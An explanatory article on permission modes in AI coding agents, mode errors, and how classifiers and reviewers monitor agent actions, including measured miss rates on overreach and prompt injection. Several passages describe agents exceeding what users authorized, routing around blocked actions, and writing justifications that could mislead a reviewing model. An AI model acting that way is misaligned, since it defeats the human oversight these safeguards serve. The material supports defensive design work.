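# Switching AI agents between approval and autonomous modes, and the errors that follow

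## What an autonomy mode is and what counts as a mode error

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files or running commands, rather than only replying in text. Many agents, especially coding agents, let the user choose a permission mode, a setting that determines which actions the agent may take without asking. Modes range from requiring approval for almost every command to letting the agent work through the whole task alone. Users can also change the mode during a task. This is convenient, but it allows a kind of error that a fixed setting does not, in which a person or some part of the software carries on as though the mode had not changed.

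### One session with a coding agent

Suppose a user opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and types "fix the failing tests". The user has chosen to start in manual mode, in which most actions that change something need the user's approval. As of November 2026, recent versions start terminal sessions in a more autonomous mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

The model produces text and cannot run anything itself. Some of that text is a tool call, a request for one action. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the tool call, adds the result to the model's next input, and queries the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool call, and one user request can lead to hundreds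 of tool calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a likely sequence for failing tests: the agent runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits the code and runs the tests again.

The first of those steps brings up an approval prompt, which is a request from the harness for the user to allow or refuse one tool call. Anthropic shows one for the command `npm test`, with four possible answers. "Yes" runs the command once. A second answer runs it and adds "don't ask again", which saves a permission rule, a stored instruction for the harness to allow, refuse or prompt the user about a named kind of action. The saved rule also applies to future sessions in the same code repository. A third answer runs the command and switches the session to auto mode, and the last is "No". Three of the four answers therefore run the command immediately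 but differ in what else they allow. A user thinking only about the test run has little reason to consider that difference.

Our user approves a few commands one at a time, finds them harmless, and switches to auto mode at the next prompt. A second model, the permission classifier, now reviews risky actions in the user's place. The label in the status bar changes from "manual mode on" to "auto mode on", and the agent edits and tests without stopping. It also starts a subagent, a second agent that does part of the task, to search through older code. The subagent has its own context and returns a summary, so its tool calls never enter the first agent's conversation, although the classifier still checks them.

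An agent may also have a sandbox, a technical boundary that limits which files and networks an action can reach. This is separate from the permission mode, which determines whether the agent asks anyone before it runs a command. A sandbox can leave some of an agent's tools uncovered. As Bolin described it in January 2026, the Codex sandbox applied only to Codex's own tool for running shell commands, and tools from outside servers had to provide their own safeguards.

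Then the user sees the agent working on a file that was supposed to stay unchanged, and wants control back. Two keys seem right for this. Esc cancels the running tool call and leaves the agent waiting for an instruction, while Shift+Tab switches the session from auto mode to manual mode. If the user presses Esc and types a correction, the session stays in auto mode, and the agent's next risky command will go to the classifier again.

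### A level fixed in advance and a dial turned during the work

Much writing about agent autonomy treats it as a property that developers give a product. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and sorts agents by the role left to the user. An operator plans and does the work, and the agent helps when called. A collaborator shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over its part at any time. A consultant gives feedback and direction and may pause the agent, but must request changes rather than make them. An approver hears from the agent only when it cannot resolve something alone, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs sign-off. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

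Feng and colleagues argue that this level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They illustrate this with an imagined agent that has the same model, tools and request at all five levels. The request is for research on the economic impact of generative AI. The agent might ask a user acting as consultant what the final report should look like, but with the user as approver, it picks a format and asks only for confirmation. They also propose that an outside body test each agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, and that the developer renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or environment change.

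A permission mode is a setting that the user can change, perhaps several times in an hour, while the model, the tools and the task stay the same. *Agent mode*, Pocock's entry in a dictionary of AI coding terms, describes one task that passes through four modes as the user's trust grows. While the approach is still open, the task runs in plan mode, in which the agent should read and propose but not change anything. The user then switches to a mode that prompts for approval, for the first delicate edits, and later to one that accepts file edits without asking. The last is bypass mode, in which nearly all actions run without review, used while the user is away and a sandbox contains the agent.

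The five roles fit this only loosely. In manual mode the user is an approver, but of far more than the consequential actions Feng and colleagues have in mind. In auto mode the user is close to an observer, but can still interrupt and redirect the agent, which their observer cannot. A certificate for such an agent would presumably have to state the highest setting a user can reach, even if most users seldom use it, so a reader could learn little from it about how the agent is running at a given moment. Feng and colleagues also raise the question of how an agent should respond when a user asks to take over, but they leave it open for developers.

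When an agent's autonomy level is adjustable, what a user learned about it last week, or even a minute ago, may no longer be true. A fixed level avoids this problem, though it can still be a bad choice.

### Norman's definition of a mode error

The psychology paper *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents in which people did something they had not meant to do, and classified some of them as mode errors. In a mode error, a person misjudges the situation and takes an action that would be right if their judgment were correct but is wrong for the actual situation. Norman attributes the error only to the misjudgment, since the person's intention is sound and they carry out the movements correctly.

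Caps lock causes an everyday mode error. Someone presses the right keys for a password without noticing that caps lock is on, and the computer rejects it. Typing practice would not help, because the mistake was failing to notice the mode.

The name comes from text editors of the period, which had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. The same keystrokes meant different things in each, and people often typed text into command mode or commands into text mode. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript and then lost the ability to undo the damage. Norman mentioned aircraft autopilots and digital watches as devices with the same weakness, but found the most examples in computer use. The year before, Norman's *Errors in Human Performance* (1980) had said that mode errors were more likely with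 computers than elsewhere.

The two works disagree on classification. In 1980 Norman counted misclassifying a situation as a "mistake", an error in forming an intention, while the 1981 article counts mode errors as "slips". The definition holds either way. More useful to a designer is Norman's claim in the later *Design rules based on analyses of human error*. He holds that many properties of existing systems make slips more likely, so slips are not just lapses by the user, and better design can prevent them.

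Claude Code has at least one control that could produce a classic mode error. While the agent is in plan mode with no prompt on the screen, Shift+Tab leaves plan mode. Once the agent has presented its plan and a prompt appears for the user to accept it, the same keys approve the plan, and the agent starts editing. A user who presses Shift+Tab just after the plan appears, meaning only to change the mode, therefore approves the plan by mistake. Anthropic warns users to press Esc first.

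Norman was writing about people, and applying the term to an AI model stretches it, but the broader use is helpful and doesn't require any view about whether a model has beliefs. Suppose the text given to the model describes manual mode, while the harness is in bypass mode. The model might propose a sweeping delete command as a first draft, which a user would be expected to refuse or narrow at the prompt. In bypass mode, the command runs without a prompt and deletes the files. It was wrong for that mode, although it suited the one described in the text. A mode error, for a person or an agent, is an action that would be right in the mode they take to be active but is wrong in the actual one.

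Many agent failures are not mode errors. If a user knows that auto mode is on and the classifier lets a harmful command through, the review failed. If a user reads a bad command in manual mode and approves it, the user judged poorly but knew which mode was on. An agent that works around a restriction correctly described to it has not mistaken the mode.

### The four places that hold the mode

In the session above, four parties each have their own version of the mode, and these versions can differ.

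The harness uses its own mode setting to decide how to handle a tool call. Anthropic states that the harness, not the model, enforces permission rules, so instructions in a prompt affect what the agent tries to do but not what the harness allows. A label on the screen reports the harness's setting, and the user forms a belief about the setting from the label, from memory, or from a key pressed some time ago. That belief can be wrong from the start of a session. For example, Claude Code ignores a request for bypass mode in a project's own settings file, so a user who makes the request there gets a session in manual mode.

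The fourth version is in the text that the model has read, and it is the easiest to overlook. At the start of a conversation, Codex sends the model a message that describes the sandbox, lists the folders the agent may write to and explains when to ask the user for permission. If the approval mode changes later, Bolin explains, the harness adds a new message in the same format and leaves the old one in place, because the provider can reuse earlier computation only when the beginning of the text stays identical. After a switch, the conversation therefore contains two descriptions of the agent's permissions, and the model behaves correctly only if it gives weight to the newer one. In a long session, the harness may also replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, which is called context compaction, and Anthropic cautions that detailed instructions from early on may be lost.

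Pocock gives a practical reason for telling the agent that it is in a planning phase. With only a gate, the agent attempts an edit, gets blocked and tries another way. The instructions steer it towards reading and proposing, so they support the same behaviour as the gate. However, developers then have to keep the instructions and the gate consistent.

To see what each of the four versions contributes, suppose the user presses Shift+Tab to switch from auto mode back to manual mode, and one version does not change.

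| What still stands at auto mode | What would follow |
|---|---|
| The user's belief | The user leaves the desk; the agent stops at the first approval prompt and waits. |
| The label on the screen | The user presses Shift+Tab again and lands one mode too far, where file edits run without asking. |
| The harness's setting | Commands keep running without a prompt while the user expects to be asked about the next one. |
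| The text the model has read | The harness asks about each command, but the agent goes on favouring progress over questions about what the user wants. |

A stale setting in the harness is the most dangerous of the four cases. When the harness is right, the error in the first row only wastes time, but the one in the second row still matters, because a wrong label leads the user to press a key and the harness acts on it. The direction of the switch also matters. After a move into auto mode, a user who still believes the agent is in manual mode will expect a prompt before anything serious happens, and may stop watching for that reason.

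A switch is safe only if all four versions of the mode change together, which in practice means before the next action runs. This division into four is a way of sorting failures, not an established theory, and some cases don't fit it neatly. A subagent reads separate text, which adds a fifth version. Permission rules also apply on top of the mode, so after one "don't ask again" the label can correctly read "manual mode on" while `npm test` runs without a prompt. The four versions agree, but a user who expects a question before every command is still wrong.

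## What each mode in a coding agent permits and who decides

The harness's mode setting determines whether a tool call runs and who or what makes the final decision. The decision can come from the user at an approval prompt, a rule that the user or an administrator stored earlier, a second model, or the agent alone. Coding agents combine these in different ways under similar names, so "auto" can mean different things in different products.

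### Claude Code's six modes

The table shows how Claude Code's modes behave in an interactive terminal session, according to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026. It leaves out the user's own permission rules, except in don't ask mode, which depends on them. The working directory is the project folder where the user started the agent.

| Mode | Runs without a prompt | Brings up a prompt | Refused |
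|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | File reads and read-only commands | Most edits, other shell commands, network access | Almost nothing |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands, such as moving and deleting, inside the working directory | Other shell commands, and changes outside the working directory | Almost nothing |
| Plan | File reads, and exploratory commands that the classifier approves | The finished plan; also commands beyond read-only ones, if auto mode is unavailable | Edits, until the user approves the plan; commands the classifier rejects |
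| Auto | File reads, edits inside the working directory, and whatever else the classifier approves | The first read outside the working directory, and a few other cases | Whatever the classifier blocks |
| Don't ask | What manual mode runs without a prompt, plus whatever the user's allow rules cover | Nothing | Everything else |
| Bypass | Nearly everything | Deletion of critical folders, and a few other cases | Almost nothing |

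Plan mode blocks edits less strictly in terminal sessions where bypass mode is also available, because there it only instructs the model not to make them. "Don't ask" mode is meant for automated jobs with nobody there to answer. The user makes every decision beforehand by writing rules, so the agent never waits. Shift+Tab doesn't reach this mode, so the user has to choose it when starting the session.

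A deny rule blocks a matching action in all six modes, including bypass. An ask rule forces a prompt in every mode except don't ask mode, which refuses the action instead. Allow rules have no effect in bypass mode because the actions they would allow are already permitted.

Claude Code also singles out commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder. In September 2026, the classifier decided whether to allow these deletions in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. By November, the terminal instead showed the user a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If the user doesn't respond in time, Claude Code denies the command and the agent continues with other work.

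The names of the modes can mislead. Manual mode is named `default` in settings files, although it is no longer the usual starting mode in a terminal. In cloud sessions, the menu shows the same setting as "Accept edits" because those sessions allow file edits in every mode. When a script runs Claude Code with nobody present, manual mode behaves much like don't ask mode, because calls that need approval fail unless the developer has set up another way to approve them.

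### A force push in each mode

Suppose the agent has fixed the tests and the model now proposes a force push. Git, the software that records most projects' history, lets developers push their saved changes to a copy they share with colleagues. An ordinary push adds to the shared history, but a force push can overwrite it, including colleagues' work.

In auto mode, the harness checks the tool call in a fixed order, and the first step that matches decides the outcome. Permission rules come first. A deny rule for pushes blocks the command, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule lets it run. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code but keeps narrower ones, so a user who allowed all pushes months ago may already have approved this one.

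If no rule matches, the harness automatically approves read-only actions and file edits in the working directory. A force push is neither, so it goes to the classifier, which blocks force pushes by default.

The user can lift that block by typing a message that names both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, which here is the branch, the line of work that the push would overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough because it doesn't name the branch. An approval covers one push unless the user says that it covers later ones too. Other blocks stay in place whatever the user types. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts sending code or secrets to an outside destination in a category that the classifier should never approve. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

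With no rules or earlier messages to consider, the other modes handle the same command as follows. Manual mode prompts the user. Accept edits mode does too, because the only commands it runs automatically are file operations. Plan mode sends the command to the classifier if auto mode is available, and to the user if it isn't. Don't ask mode refuses the command, and bypass mode runs it immediately.

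Manual and auto mode also leave the work in different states. In manual mode, the agent waits at the prompt and does not push until the user approves. When auto mode blocks an action, the harness gives the model the reason, usually just the name of the rule, and the agent looks for another way to finish. The user may come back to a different solution from the one they expected, without having been asked about it.

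Auto mode's permissions have also changed over time. *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, a newsletter item, dates the launch to 24 March 2026. The default rules at launch blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By November, they allowed ordinary pushes to the main branch of the repository the agent was working in, as long as the content raised no other concern. A user who learned the rules in spring and never checked them again would be wrong about what auto mode allows, even if they knew it was on.

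### Codex's three settings

OpenAI splits the decision into parts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three settings for Codex:

- `sandbox_mode` limits what a command can reach. The options are `read-only`; `workspace-write`, which allows edits and routine commands inside the project folder; and `danger-full-access`, which removes the boundary.
- `approval_policy` determines when Codex stops for approval. With `on-request`, it stops when the agent needs to cross the sandbox boundary. With `never`, it doesn't stop.
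- `approvals_reviewer` determines who answers, either the user or a second agent. OpenAI calls the second option Auto-review.

The next table shows what would happen to the same force push under each common combination. A push needs network access, which the `workspace-write` sandbox blocks by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| Sandbox | Approval policy | Reviewer | A force push |
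|---|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | `on-request` | User | Brings up a prompt |
| `read-only` | `never` | None | Fails |
| `workspace-write` | `on-request` | User | Brings up a prompt |
| `workspace-write` | `on-request` | Auto-review | Goes to the second agent |
| `workspace-write` | `never` | None | Fails |
| `danger-full-access` | `never` | None | Runs |

A single dial would have to rank these combinations from less to more autonomy, but some have no natural order. With `workspace-write` and `never`, the agent edits files freely but cannot push, even if the user would have agreed. With `read-only` and `on-request`, it needs permission for the smallest edit but can push if the user agrees. The first setup lets the agent work more independently, while the second lets it do more with the user's approval. A dial on which fewer questions mean more power has no good place for an agent that never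 asks and can do little. Claude Code handles that case with a "don't ask" mode outside its usual cycle and a sandbox as a separate control.

Codex's settings are not fully independent, though. Under `on-request`, most prompts come from an attempt to cross the boundary, so removing the boundary also removes most of the prompts. Crosley (2026), in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, notes that users who wanted full access with a question before every step used to get something close to it from a third policy, `untrusted`. That policy required approval for any command that could change something, and OpenAI retired it on 20 August 2026. A user who wants a prompt before particular commands now has to write a rule for them, such as Crosley's example for `git push`.

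If the retired `untrusted` setting is still in a settings file, Codex refuses to start and names the setting, so nobody ends up working under a substitute policy they didn't choose. Codex is less strict when an old sandbox setting conflicts with a profile, which OpenAI's *Permissions* introduces as a newer way to specify exactly which files and websites commands can reach. If an old `sandbox_mode` line remains in any settings file that Codex loads, it normally overrides the user's default profile, and the user may believe that the profile's limits are in force when they are not.

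The menu in OpenAI's apps combines these settings into three choices, so most people will never see them separately. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") lists the choices as "Ask for approval", "Approve for me" and "Full access". The first two have the same sandbox and differ only in the reviewer. Full access removes both the sandbox and the review, so switching from the second choice to the third is a much larger change than switching from the first to the second.

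### Other products

Snowflake, a data company, offers default approvals, auto and bypass modes in its agent CoCo. Its auto mode also uses a classifier, but according to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, it prompts the user about a risky action, whereas Claude Code would normally block the action and let the agent try something else. The CoCo user therefore decides whether the action runs, but the agent may wait a long time for an answer. If the classifier fails, CoCo falls back to the normal prompt, while Claude Code denies an action for which it gets no verdict.

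CoCo's setting also covers the whole machine, so someone who turns on bypass for a throwaway experiment in one chat turns it on for every chat in every project. In Claude Code, changing the mode during a terminal session affects that session.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial agents tended either to prompt users frequently or to rely on automatic review that users could barely inspect or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat prompted users for every action covered by a permission policy, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve such actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, did not let users set any permissions for that browser.

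None of the academic proposals fully combined low user effort, formally defined policies and enforcement by ordinary code. They also mostly overlooked the ability to change permissions after the agent starts, which commercial products offer. Mode errors depend on that ability, so designers of switchable agents can take little guidance from this literature.

### What the reviewing model receives

Claude Code's permission classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls except simple lookups, and the project's file of standing instructions. The harness removes the agent's own prose and tool results from the classifier's input.

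Anthropic gives different reasons for withholding the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier. An agent can write a persuasive justification, for example that the user implicitly approved an action earlier, and a classifier that reads this may accept it. Tool results can bring hostile text from files and web pages into a session. A separate check scans the results before they reach the agent and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

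Anthropic chose to give the classifier user messages and tool calls as a compromise after trying other inputs. Adding back the prose and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The compromise leaves the classifier without context it sometimes needs. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job in a list or made it up. Claude Code now fills some of these gaps with facts that the harness collects itself, without relying on the agent's account. For instance, before a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, the harness checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

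Subagents need an extra check. Inside a subagent's conversation, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task looks as if the user had authorized it. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. It reviews the subagent's actions again when the subagent finishes, but by then it can only attach a warning to the report.

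To limit cost, the classifier runs in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. Calls that pass go ahead, and only flagged calls go to the second stage, where the model receives the same input but reasons before answering. The second stage can therefore reverse a needless block but cannot catch a dangerous call that the first stage allowed.

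OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice about what its reviewer is given. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer normally receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs, among other things, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks to fill in missing context. It therefore has a better chance of finding out where a job name came from, but it also receives the agent messages and tool outputs that Anthropic decided to keep out.

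The two companies also send different actions for review. In Claude Code, most shell commands go to the classifier, even when they affect only the project folder. Codex runs anything the sandbox permits without review, and only requests to go beyond the sandbox reach the reviewer. Its effectiveness therefore depends heavily on where the user sets the sandbox boundary, and OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust that boundary first. The Codex reviewer always denies actions it rates as critical risks, and for high-risk actions it requires enough evidence that the user authorized them.

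### How often the reviewers are wrong

At launch, Anthropic published results from three tests of its classifier. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized.

The two-stage design partly explains this pattern. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls, enough to make auto mode tiresome, and would have missed only 1.8% of the leaks. The second stage removed nearly all the needless blocks but also let through some dangerous calls that the first stage had flagged.

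The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use and the least certain. It represents about nine missed actions out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also wasn't random. Anthropic took the actions from sessions where an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later, so the test could not include overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes), and the classifier could treat this as permission for a force push even though the user hadn't mentioned one. The current requirement to name the branch seems aimed at this mistake. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode, focused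 on the same weakness, using tasks with deliberately ambiguous authorization.

Anthropic published newer figures in August 2026, but they don't include a repeat of the test on real overreach. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Among the attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This suggests that the classifier improved generally, not just on known attacks.

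In another study, which also tested human reviewers, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The miss rates of 17%, 11% and 7% each come from a different set of actions, so they are not evidence of steady progress. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them to run without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The sandbox spared the user far more questions than auto-review did.

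A 99% approval rate means that the reviewer seldom blocks the agent, but not that its approvals were right, so Trębacz and colleagues tested that separately. Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. It also denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections (hostile text meant to redirect the agent) that aimed to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. With destructive deletions and data tampering included, that figure fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough to deny.

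OpenAI's miss rate of just under 10% for overreach is hard to compare with Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and don't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees.

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested the two products side by side in an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, running 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this gap comes from the agents' own resistance to the attacks, so the test is weak evidence of which reviewer is better. With no classifier, in bypass mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models on average, which left the classifier almost nothing to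 stop. Auto-review had much more to stop, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Full access mode.

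## What happens when the mode changes

Each reviewer works only while its own mode is active, and a session can change modes many times before the task ends. A state machine can describe these changes by listing the states a system can be in, here the permission modes, and the events that move it between them. Some events are direct commands, such as pressing Shift+Tab. Others cause an indirect mode change, which the user did not command, such as an automatic fallback after the classifier has blocked several actions.

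### The transitions in Claude Code

The table follows Anthropic's documentation from November 2026. "Broad allow rules" are stored rules that let the agent run almost any code, such as one that allows every Python command.

| Trigger | Old mode | New mode | Notice to the user | What Claude Code does with stored rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift+Tab | Auto | Manual | New label in the status bar | Restores broad allow rules |
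| Shift+Tab | Manual | Accept edits | New label | Nothing |
| Shift+Tab | Accept edits | Plan | New label | Nothing |
| Shift+Tab | Plan | Auto, or bypass if the session has it enabled | New label, no confirmation for auto | Sets broad allow rules aside on entering auto |
| "Yes, and switch to auto mode" at an approval prompt | Manual or accept edits | Auto | The wording of the answer, then a new label | Sets broad allow rules aside |
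| Approval of a plan | Plan | Depends on the answer and the session | The wording of the answer, then a new label | Sets broad allow rules aside if the new mode is auto |
| 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in total | Auto | Auto, paused, with approval prompts | An approval prompt | Presumably nothing, since the session has not left auto mode |
| Approval of the action at that prompt | Auto, paused | Auto | The user's own answer | Presumably nothing |
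| An administrator turns auto mode off | Auto | Presumably manual | "auto mode disabled by settings" | Restores broad allow rules |
| A new session | None | From a launch option, a settings file or the built-in default | The label, plus a one-time notice when the default first selects auto | Sets broad allow rules aside if the session starts in auto |

A subagent can also start in a different mode from the one its developer chose. Developers can give a subagent its own permission mode, but *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) states that the main agent's mode overrides it when that mode is accept edits, auto or bypass. If a user switches the main session to auto and the agent then starts a subagent that was meant to run in a stricter mode, the subagent runs in auto instead. According to Soldani, organizations can export a log of mode changes, so they can later check which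 mode was active when a command ran.

### Direct switches

Shift+Tab cycles through the modes in one direction. One press takes a session from auto to manual, but returning to auto takes three more, through accept edits and plan.

Anthropic adds bypass mode to this cycle only if the user enabled it when starting the session. It then comes after plan and before auto, so going from manual to auto takes four presses. Someone used to three presses would stop in bypass, where nearly everything runs without review. Even a user who presses four times is briefly in bypass, and a command the agent proposes at that moment could run immediately.

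Claude Code does not ask for confirmation when the user cycles into auto mode. For bypass mode, it shows a warning the first time the user starts an interactive session with the mode enabled, and the user has to accept responsibility for what the agent does without checks. Claude Code saves that answer, so later sessions normally skip the warning. The user therefore sees the warning at launch, perhaps weeks before pressing the key that switches a session into bypass mode.

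Anthropic states that users can't change the mode by asking for it in the conversation. The request goes to the model, but the harness controls the setting. Typing `/plan` before a message does work, because the harness recognises it as a command. The rule that the agent cannot change the mode may have one exception, since Anthropic's launch description of auto mode included plan-mode transitions among the tools the agent could use without review.

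A request in chat can still have some effect, which makes it easy to mistake for a mode change. Suppose the user types "ask me before you change anything" in auto mode. The model may follow the instruction, and the classifier treats such limits as a reason to block the actions they cover. But Claude Code approves file edits inside the working directory without consulting the classifier, so for those edits the user depends on the model alone. The agent may ask before its next edit, as it would in manual mode, and then make a later one without asking.

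Auto mode also changes the harness's instructions to the model, which now encourage the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions unless the user's request calls for them. Switching to auto therefore removes questions about permission and many questions about what the user wants.

### Switches bundled with another decision

When the agent finishes a plan, Claude Code asks the user whether to go ahead. The agent can't edit files in plan mode, so the user also chooses the mode for the work in the same prompt. The user can approve the plan and review each edit, approve it and let the agent work with fewer interruptions, or keep planning.

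The mode selected by the answer that allows fewer interruptions depends on the session. It is normally auto mode, but it is accept edits if auto mode is unavailable, and bypass if the user started the session with bypass enabled. Anthropic writes "BYPASS PERMISSIONS" in capitals in the bypass version, which should help. Even so, a user who habitually chooses the same position on the list can get any of the three modes. An optional setting makes this worse by adding another answer at the top, which approves the plan and clears the planning conversation.

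At this point, the user is mainly judging whether the plan is good. Choosing a mode requires a separate judgment about how much supervision the work needs, because a sound plan can still include a risky step. Combining the two choices saves a separate dialog, and the prompt names the new mode, so a user who reads the answer carefully is better informed than one who changes the mode with Shift+Tab.

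The option "Yes, and switch to auto mode" at an approval prompt is harder to justify, because the session could have stayed in its current mode. Claude Code shows this option in manual and accept edits modes when auto mode is available, but omits it when one of the user's ask rules caused the prompt, because auto mode would still show that prompt.

### Automatic fallback

Claude Code pauses auto mode and shows approval prompts if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Users can't change either limit. The session total resets only when it reaches 20 and triggers a pause.

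The two limits catch different problems. At the 0.4% rate of needless blocks that Anthropic measured at launch, an agent doing nothing wrong would make about 5,000 calls before reaching 20 blocks. Three independent mistakes in a row would have about a one in 16 million chance of happening. In practice, the mistakes aren't independent, because a classifier that lacks a fact about the user's systems will keep making the same error. Anthropic says missing context usually causes repeated blocks. Fallback is probably uncommon under either limit. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll software company, only about 10% of sessions after mid-May 2026 included any blocks.

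The return to auto mode is easier to miss than the fallback. If the user approves the action at the prompt, auto mode resumes, and the next risky action goes to the classifier again. A user who sees a prompt after the agent has been working alone could reasonably conclude that the session now asks before risky actions. A user who wants to keep reviewing actions also has to switch to manual mode.

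According to OpenAI, Codex shows a warning and interrupts a turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the turn's last 50 reviews. A turn is one user request and all the work the agent does in response. Any outcome other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. Ten denials in 50 reviews is a rate of 20%, about twenty times the rate in the snapshot of internal use by Trębacz and colleagues.

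The user can then type `/approve` and choose one denied action for Codex to retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the request still goes through Auto-review, which may deny it again. The session stays in the same mode, so the user has less to keep track of, but the work stops until the user returns.

Claude Code has no one to prompt during an unattended run. At launch in March 2026, Anthropic said that such a run would end when it reached the block limit. By November, Anthropic said that Claude Code would instead refuse the action and let the agent continue. A developer relying on the earlier description might take a completed run as evidence that the classifier had not repeatedly blocked the agent, which is no longer a safe inference.

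Claude Code shows a two-minute prompt before deleting a critical folder, even in bypass mode. After three of these prompts expire without an answer, it stops showing them and immediately denies further deletions of this kind. It starts showing the prompts again when the user sends a new message.

An administrator can also end auto mode during a session. Once the new setting reaches the user's machine, a session in auto mode leaves it and displays a message. In versions before 2.1.251, a running session stayed in auto mode until it ended, even if an administrator had turned the mode off for the organization. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its own servers. Once a session receives that change, auto mode stays off until the session ends, even if Anthropic restores it before then.

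### New sessions and the 2026 change of default

A terminal session takes its mode from the launch option if the user gave one, otherwise from the settings files, or from the built-in default if neither sets a mode. That default was manual mode until 14 August 2026, when Anthropic changed it to auto mode for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. After the change, the same command in the same folder started an agent that asked far fewer questions.

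Anthropic argued that the change would make most users safer because auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review in its tests. That may be true, and still leave a user mistaken about who is reviewing the agent's actions. The notice depended on what the user had set before:

- Users with no default of their own got a notice in the product.
- Users who had chosen another default kept it, but Claude Code might ask once whether they wanted to change to auto mode.
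- Users whose administrator had set a default saw no change.

In a terminal, the notice appears once, at the top of the first session that starts in auto mode because of the built-in default. The timing was confusing for some users because, according to Anthropic's September documentation, the first session after upgrading to a version with the new default still started in manual mode. A user who checked the label after upgrading would have seen "manual mode on", but the next session could have started in auto mode.

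Anthropic extended the change in stages, at first leaving auto mode optional for large organizations and for people who used Claude Code through cloud providers. From version 2.1.283, auto mode became the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan and provider, though sessions in organizations with a special configuration for health data still start in manual mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

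Before version 2.1.302, some scripted runs could start in auto mode if they did not download Anthropic's remote settings. Since that version, they start in manual mode unless the developer chooses another. After an upgrade, a job that used to finish could fail partway through because nobody was there to approve its actions.

If a project's settings file requests auto mode, Claude Code ignores the request. But Anthropic says it then uses the built-in default, which is now auto, rather than the mode in the user's personal settings. Read literally, this means that a user who has chosen manual mode for every session would still start in auto in that project, as the project's file requested. A launch option such as `--permission-mode manual` takes priority over these settings.

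How long a switch lasts depends on the interface. According to the September documentation, changing the mode in a terminal affected only that session. In Anthropic's extension for the code editor VS Code, choosing manual, accept edits or auto normally also set the mode for later conversations, but choosing plan or bypass did not. The desktop app remembered the user's choice separately for each folder. Someone who uses the same agent in a terminal and an editor could therefore make the same switch in both and find the next day that it still applied only in the editor.

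Claude Code uses different rules to choose the mode for a resumed session than for a new one. Codex restores the original conversation, and OpenAI's *Codex App Server* lets a program supply different settings when it reopens one. The conversation can then continue with its full history but different permissions, while the older messages still describe the previous permissions.

### Stored rules and pending checks

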